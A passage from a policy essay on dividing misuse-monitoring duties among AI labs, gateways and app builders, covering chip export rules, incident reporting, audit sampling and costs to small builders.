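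If the reseller convincingly lied about its customer, the seller may have broken no rule, but it can't protect itself by refusing to ask.

If the Chinese-owned company instead becomes a customer a year after the sale, the seller no longer controls the chips, so the data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, has to get the licence. This is sensible because the operator, unlike the seller, can see who the current customers are. Morrison Foerster notes that the duty applies even to someone who took no part in the original sale. It also applies if the American chips are inside a foreign-made server.

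The rule adds up the chips at connected sites, but it apparently doesn't cover a company that rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centres. It would be awkward to train one large model across those chips, but they could run ten copies of a finished one.

The 90-day period for data centres that already served such customers ends on about 17 February 2027. Data centres without a licence by then may face restrictions on future chip exports. BIS is also watching for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements, like those the rule already imposes on chips for Malaysia and four other countries.

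The details could still change, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method for adding up linked sites among the main points for companies to raise. It also says some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals are open to dispute, so the old position on remote access is still contested despite the new rule.

### Checking everyone, or checking large customers

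The June letter and the November rule address different technologies, but either could be a model for how a government makes companies check their customers' users.

| | June letter | November rule |
|---|---|---|
| What needed a licence | Foreign access to two of Anthropic's models | Advanced chips for certain data centres |
| Whose use counted | Every foreign national's | Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or other listed places |
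| Smallest use covered | A single question | More than the power of about 760 H100s |
| Who had to check | Anthropic | The chip seller at first, then the data centre |
| Effect on an honest homework app | It lost the model | Usually none |

The November rule is much easier to follow because it covers fewer customers. A data centre might have a dozen customers that rent hundreds of chips, and it can ask each for its ownership records. Anthropic would have had to check hundreds of millions of people, many of whom it knew only through another company.

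Ownership checks can still miss a shell company like the one MiniMax used to resell Claude. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. The chips that run these systems can also train a chatbot, so a data centre that relies on this exemption needs more than the customer's word about what it is running.

A lab could use a similar threshold by asking gateways to identify only the owners of their largest customers. That would exempt the homework app while it was small, but it would miss most proxy networks, which already spread their traffic over thousands of accounts. Unlike connected data centres, which are linked by cables, these accounts may have nothing obvious in common.

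A lab can't learn much about misuse inside an app from nationality or ownership. A student could use the homework app to threaten a classmate even if its founders, investors and students were all American.

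## How should duties and monitoring be divided along the chain?

The lab, the gateway and the homework app's founders could each act when a student threatens a classmate, but each can assume that another will. In 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops technical standards, held workshops with about 200 outside experts on monitoring AI systems after launch. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists "who monitors?" among the questions that remained open. Participants also asked what companies should report up the chain to the lab and what they should pass down to builders.

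### Regulate labs, builders or neither

Williams and colleagues compare three approaches. They write about businesses that modify a model, but most of their arguments also apply to a business that uses one unmodified, like the homework app.

Governments could make labs responsible for limiting the harm that builders do. A lab might have to vet its customers, monitor how they modify the model and cut off any that disable its safeguards. There are few labs, they have plenty of staff, and many already take some of these steps. But a regulator couldn't act directly against a reckless builder, and a lab that feared a fine might ban useful products or store far more conversations than it needs.

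Governments could instead regulate builders directly, for example by requiring them to register, test their products and report safety incidents to the lab. This would be difficult because there are so many builders. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's service for OpenAI models grew from over 1,000 customer organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Reed and colleagues add that the businesses that adapt models are often smaller and less technically capable than labs, even though they work closest to where the harm occurs. Some honest builders would give up, and others would ignore the rules because they didn't expect anyone to check.

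Under the third approach, governments would publish voluntary guidance and leave the rest to tort law. This is quick and cheap, and courts could use the guidance to judge whether a company had been careful. But careless builders can ignore the guidance, and people can sue under tort law only after someone has been harmed.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance, adding duties for labs when governments regulate them, and regulating builders only if these measures are not enough. Even then, the rules would apply only to builders that modify a regulated model, and only if they knowingly weaken its safeguards or have another reason to think they have made it unacceptably dangerous. Those builders would have to register and show that they had the risk under control.

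That is a sensible response to dangerous modifications, but it wouldn't apply to the homework app, whose founders haven't modified anything. Their problem is that nobody reads their mailbox, and a lab can't read it for them. Builders therefore need a few duties of their own, even if labs and gateways do most of the checking.

### What the voluntary guidance asks for

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), written mainly for labs, advises them to ask the companies that distribute their models to monitor for misuse and share how they do it. It also advises labs to tell builders how to manage misuse, and to promise not to sue or ban outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith. The document is a draft that NIST revised after comments from more than 70 experts, and there doesn't seem to be a final version.

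For each practice, the draft lists documents that a company should keep. For incident response, it lists a summary of the process and of who is responsible for what. The homework app's founders could write such a summary in an afternoon without ever handling an incident. A log of when each complaint arrived and what someone did about it would be much better evidence.

The US government doesn't seem likely to turn this guidance into duties soon. The institute that wrote the draft is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The tasks NIST lists for it include voluntary standards, voluntary agreements with developers and tests for national security risks. None of the listed tasks concerns how application builders handle misuse.

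The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and campaign groups, has tried to assign duties to each kind of company. Its *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* lists 15 measures from a 2024 workshop with GitHub and names the main actors for each. It makes builders and the services that host models responsible for punishing users who break the rules. For incident reporting channels, it names labs, hosts and builders as main actors. A classmate who receives a threat could then have three places to report it, and each company could assume that another was dealing with it. The Partnership on AI itself warns that responsibilities can go unmet.

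Guidance also achieves little if nobody checks the resulting documents. OpenAI requires custom GPTs that use outside services to link to a privacy policy, but *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) reports that OpenAI doesn't review what the policy says. Of the 109 links in that study, 92 worked, and one of the others was a placeholder the developer had never replaced. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) found worse results among medical GPTs. Only 73 of the 170 that connected to outside services had a policy that people could open, and nearly 70% of the 38 policies analysed failed the study's compliance test.

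### A record for every duty

Nearly all the duties in the table below have a precedent in labs' terms, export controls or the guidance above, but no law or published framework covers all of them. Each company does the part it is best placed to do and keeps a record that someone else can check.

| Duty | Builder | Intermediary | Lab | Records that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written misuse policy | Writes it and names the person in charge | Collects it at sign-up | Reads it if the app is high-risk | Dated policy; monthly count of suspended accounts; lab's notes |
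| User accounts | Requires a login and tries to keep blocked users out | Verifies the builder and its owners | Verifies the intermediary | Sign-up and suspension logs; signed forms listing each check |
| Identifiers | Gives each user a random code | Passes the code on unchanged | Acts against one user before a whole app | Test messages that arrive with the right code; log of blocks |
| Incident reports | Reports serious misuse within days | Passes reports up and warnings down | Replies, and tells the builder what it has detected | Time-stamped copies held by each company |
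| Testing of live apps | Permits secret test accounts | Helps to trace test messages | Runs the tests or pays someone to | Test conversations; time taken to answer a test complaint |
| Appeals | Answers its users first | Forwards cases the builder can't settle | Reviews its own blocks | Date, reason and outcome of each appeal |

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that chip exporters sign a standard form for the government. The form would confirm that they screened the customer against every relevant list, verified its ultimate owners, and either found no red flags or resolved and documented them. A gateway could fill in a similar form for each of its large customers. If the lab later found that a customer was a concealed reseller, the lab could ask exactly what the gateway had checked.

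A builder could falsify its own records, so the lab needs to compare them with something the builder doesn't control. Suppose the lab's testers send the homework app a complaint on a Tuesday. If the complaint log has no entry for that day, either the log is incomplete or the complaint never reached anyone. The lab can check the gateway similarly, by tracing distinctive phrases its testers used.

Requirements that nobody tests tend to disappear along the chain. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced open-model licences and found that the ones designed to forbid uses such as surveillance survived only 4.2% of the steps from a model to an application. Hosted models are easier to control, but the finding is still a reason to ask gateways for something a lab can test, such as an unchanged code, as well as a promise to pass on the rules.

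Incident reports should contain as little personal information as possible. Rao and colleagues cite a finding that privacy promises to business customers can prevent companies from sharing information. To report a threat, the builder could send the date, the type of misuse, the action it took and the sender's code, but leave out the conversation and both students' names. The lab would ask for more only if it had a specific reason.

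The appeal route has to do more than reverse a block. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, distinguish four responses to harm in AI supply chains. For a student blocked by mistake, recourse would mean lifting the block, repair would mean restoring their saved work, reparation could be a refund, and prevention would mean fixing the cause of the mistake. The builder can do the first three, provided the lab can unblock a code, which OpenAI currently can't do. Usually only the lab can fix its classifier, so it needs to hear about successful appeals.

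Labs could put most of these duties into their contracts now. But a gateway that asks more of its customers than its rivals do may lose customers, just as pressure from businesses led Anthropic to soften its data retention rule. A law should therefore set a short list of minimum duties for everyone, perhaps the written policy, the unchanged identifiers and the incident reports. Regulators could focus on labs and large gateways, which are few enough to inspect. A company that kept good records could use them to qualify for a safe harbour.

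### Matching the duties to the risk

The full list of duties would be far too much for two students testing an idea on 50 friends. Duties should become stricter as the model becomes more capable of serious harm, as the app reaches more people, and as the end user becomes harder for the lab to see. Labs should not combine these three factors into a single risk score, because each calls for different duties.

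| Factor | When it is low | When it is high |
|---|---|---|
| Model's dangerous capabilities | Two or three questions at sign-up | Outside evidence of the customer's purpose, and closer monitoring |
| App's reach | A template policy and a complaints address that works | Staff to handle complaints, regular secret tests and published figures |
| Distance between lab and end user | A random code for each user | Gateway checks on builders, with a deadline for answering the lab's questions |

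A hacking tool with 20 expert users would need strict checks on what it is used for but hardly any complaints staff. The homework app needs only light checks on use but a large complaints staff. An app for children should also move up the scale sooner than one for adults.

The number of users is a better measure of a builder's reach than company size. Williams and colleagues mention the number of employees as one possible threshold for regulating builders, but five people could run an app with a million users. Another possible threshold is the computing power used to modify a model, but a builder that only writes a system prompt uses none for this.

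Focusing on popular apps would also save a lot of work, because most apps are hardly used. Ogundoyin and colleagues found 6,233 medical GPTs in OpenAI's store, of which 5,334 had fewer than 100 conversations each, or at most about 530,000 in total. The 15 most popular had at least 100,000 each, or at least 1.5 million in total.

A builder might split one large product into ten small ones to stay below a threshold, so the lab or gateway should add up the users of all apps that share an owner or a payment method.

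### The homework app as it grows

With 50 users, the founders would need about an hour to tell the gateway that they are building a tutor for schoolchildren, adapt a template policy and give each account a random code. At 100,000 students, the gateway would ask who reads the complaints and send a test complaint to check. At a million, secret testers would try the app twice a year. Every three months, the founders would report how many complaints they received, how many accounts they suspended and how long they took.

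If an app has a million student users, one in a thousand complains each month, and each complaint takes ten minutes to handle, the complaints take about 170 hours a month, or roughly one full-time job. A company with that many users should be able to pay someone to do this.

Now suppose a student reports threats from a classmate. An employee reads the messages, suspends the sender and files an incident report. The gateway passes the report to the lab, which looks up the sender's code and finds that its classifier never flagged the threats. The lab has learned about a weakness it would have struggled to find in its own data, where a missed threat looks the same as a harmless request.

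If the founders ignore the mailbox instead, the lab's next test complaint will go unanswered. The lab could first refuse requests from codes it hasn't seen before. Existing students would keep their tutor, but the app couldn't take on new ones until somebody dealt with the complaints. The lab would suspend the whole app only if the founders still did nothing. Refusing new codes works only if the codes are genuine and stay the same between visits, which is another reason to test them.

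A company that kept passing its tests could earn advance approval, like a validated end user.

### Which builders to audit

Suppose that a lab has 10,000 builders, that 2% of them fail to enforce their misuse policies, and that it can afford 200 audits a year. If it chooses builders at random, it should find about

200 × 2% = 4 failures.

Now suppose that red flags, such as missing identifiers or unanswered complaints, pick out a group of 1,000 builders in which 10% are failing. If the lab spends all its audits on that group, it should find about

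200 × 10% = 20 failures.

The same budget finds five times as many failing builders. But the group with red flags contains only 100 of the 200 failing builders. The other 100 are among the 9,000 that show no red flags, and they would never have to worry about an audit.

The lab should therefore keep some random audits. If it used 150 audits on the risky group and chose 50 builders at random from everyone, it would find about 16 failures instead of 20, but no builder could be sure of avoiding an audit. Fifty random audits a year are too few to estimate the overall failure rate from one year's results, because they have a 36% chance of finding no failures (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The lab would have to combine results from several years.

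When choosing which apps to audit first, a lab should consider how many people a failure would affect as well as how likely it is. An app with a million users and a 2% chance of failing puts 20,000 users at risk on average, while an app with 1,000 users and a 10% chance puts 100 at risk. The lab should audit the large app first, even though the small one is five times as likely to fail.

Data from OpenAI's store suggest that popular products aren't safer either. Ogundoyin and colleagues used a language model to score the names, descriptions and suggested questions of 1,500 medical GPTs against OpenAI's policies. They judged that 54.3% of the 1,000 most popular broke the rules, compared with 48.0% of a middle group and 33.6% of the least popular. At those rates, a lab that audited 200 products would find about 109 violators if it chose them from the top group, or 67 if it chose them from the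 bottom one. This difference is much smaller than in the invented example, so most of the benefit of auditing popular products would come from their larger number of users.

These rates are so high partly because of how the researchers defined a violation. They looked at how each GPT presented itself and used a statistical method to choose the score that counted as a failure. By contrast, *GPTRACKER*, by Shen, Shen and colleagues, collected 755,297 custom GPTs of all kinds and, according to Ogundoyin and colleagues, flagged just over 2,000 violations, or about 0.3%. A lab has to decide what counts as a failure before it can know whether its audits are working. An unanswered test complaint is a good choice because two auditors would rarely disagree about it.

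Labs can also save effort by auditing companies instead of individual products. In the medical data, 20 creators made 1,620 of the 6,233 GPTs, and one of them made 690. If a creator uses the same policy and complaints system for all its products, one audit could cover hundreds of them.

### The cost to small builders

A written policy costs about the same to prepare for an app with 50 users as for one with a million. If the full list of duties cost $3,000 a year, that would be $60 per user for the smaller app and less than a cent for the larger one. Williams and colleagues warn that such costs could keep start-ups out of the market and leave it to larger companies.

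Scaling the duties removes most of this problem, and shared tools can remove more. Gateways could create the random codes and run a complaints system for all their small customers. Standard contracts would also help, because a small builder could adopt one without paying a lawyer to write it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act encourages the AI Office to write voluntary model terms for agreements between companies in the chain, and that existing sample clauses are meant to reduce the larger company's advantage in negotiations.

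Templates make it easier to have a policy that nobody follows, which is how the homework app's founders got into trouble. This matters less if the lab judges builders mainly by how they respond to a test complaint. The cost objection is therefore fairly weak for small apps that use ordinary models, but it is stronger for a small company that needs a model with dangerous capabilities, because checking the company's purpose takes time even if it has few users.

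### Labs as inspectors of their competitors

OpenAI sells its own coding tools, so when it cut off Cursor, it also weakened a competitor. An audit could show a lab how many users a rival has and what it plans to launch. A lab might also find faults in a competitor's app that it would overlook in its own. Hopkins and colleagues point out that an app built around one model's quirks can be expensive to move to another, so even the threat of suspension could do a lot of damage.

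An outside auditor could help by running the same tests on the lab's own apps and its customers' apps, and telling the lab only whether a customer had passed and which problems it had to fix. NIST's draft also includes a role for outside auditors in setting standards, though mainly for checking labs. Before suspending a customer that competes with it, a lab could be required to give written reasons and let someone independent review them, except in an emergency.

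Even so, the objection remains fairly strong. The lab may choose and pay the auditor, and it can still raise its prices or stop supplying a rival for commercial reasons. It is also tempted to be lenient with its biggest customers, because strict enforcement could cost it a lot of revenue. Publishing the number of audits and suspensions by customer size would make favouritism easier to spot, but wouldn't prevent it.

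### Private rules for lawful uses

Suppose a charity builds an app that answers teenagers' questions about sex. The app is legal, but a lab's classifier may flag many of its conversations, and the charity may remove useful answers to avoid failing an audit. The more effectively labs enforce their policies along the chain, the more their private rules determine what people can do with AI. Williams and colleagues also worry that duties on labs could entrench the labs' power and encourage widespread surveillance.

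Lawmakers could limit this by applying the compulsory duties only to a short list of serious harms, such as threats, fraud, child sexual abuse material and help with weapons. Labs could still have stricter rules in their contracts, but builders wouldn't have to report lawful conduct that broke those rules. Labs would also have to tell a builder which rule it had broken.

This objection remains strong, because an appeal helps only if the lab has misapplied its rule. If the rule itself forbids sex education for teenagers, the charity will lose every appeal. It could try another lab, since labs' rules differ, but only a few companies make the most capable models. A shared list of suspended builders would worsen the problem if it included companies that had broken a lab's rules without doing anything illegal.

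### Misusers who run their own models

Anyone can avoid all these checks by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own computer. The Partnership on AI concedes that monitoring may then be infeasible, and Williams and colleagues think many duties on labs would be impractical for open models.

Much of the scheme would still work for consumer apps. If the homework app ran an open-weight model on its own servers, it would still have accounts, a complaints mailbox and perhaps a page in an app store. The founders could do everything in the builder's column, and an app store or a regulator could send the test complaints. Many builders rent open-weight models from hosting companies, which can monitor the traffic as a lab would.

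Criminals who run a private copy of a model can escape these duties and monitoring, as can builders that move to an open-weight model and sell access outside the app stores. Strict duties may even encourage such moves, which is another reason to keep them light for harmless apps. The objection that people can escape oversight is strongest for fraud and sexual images, which don't require the most advanced models. It is much weaker for a teenager who threatens a classmate using whatever app is already on their phone.
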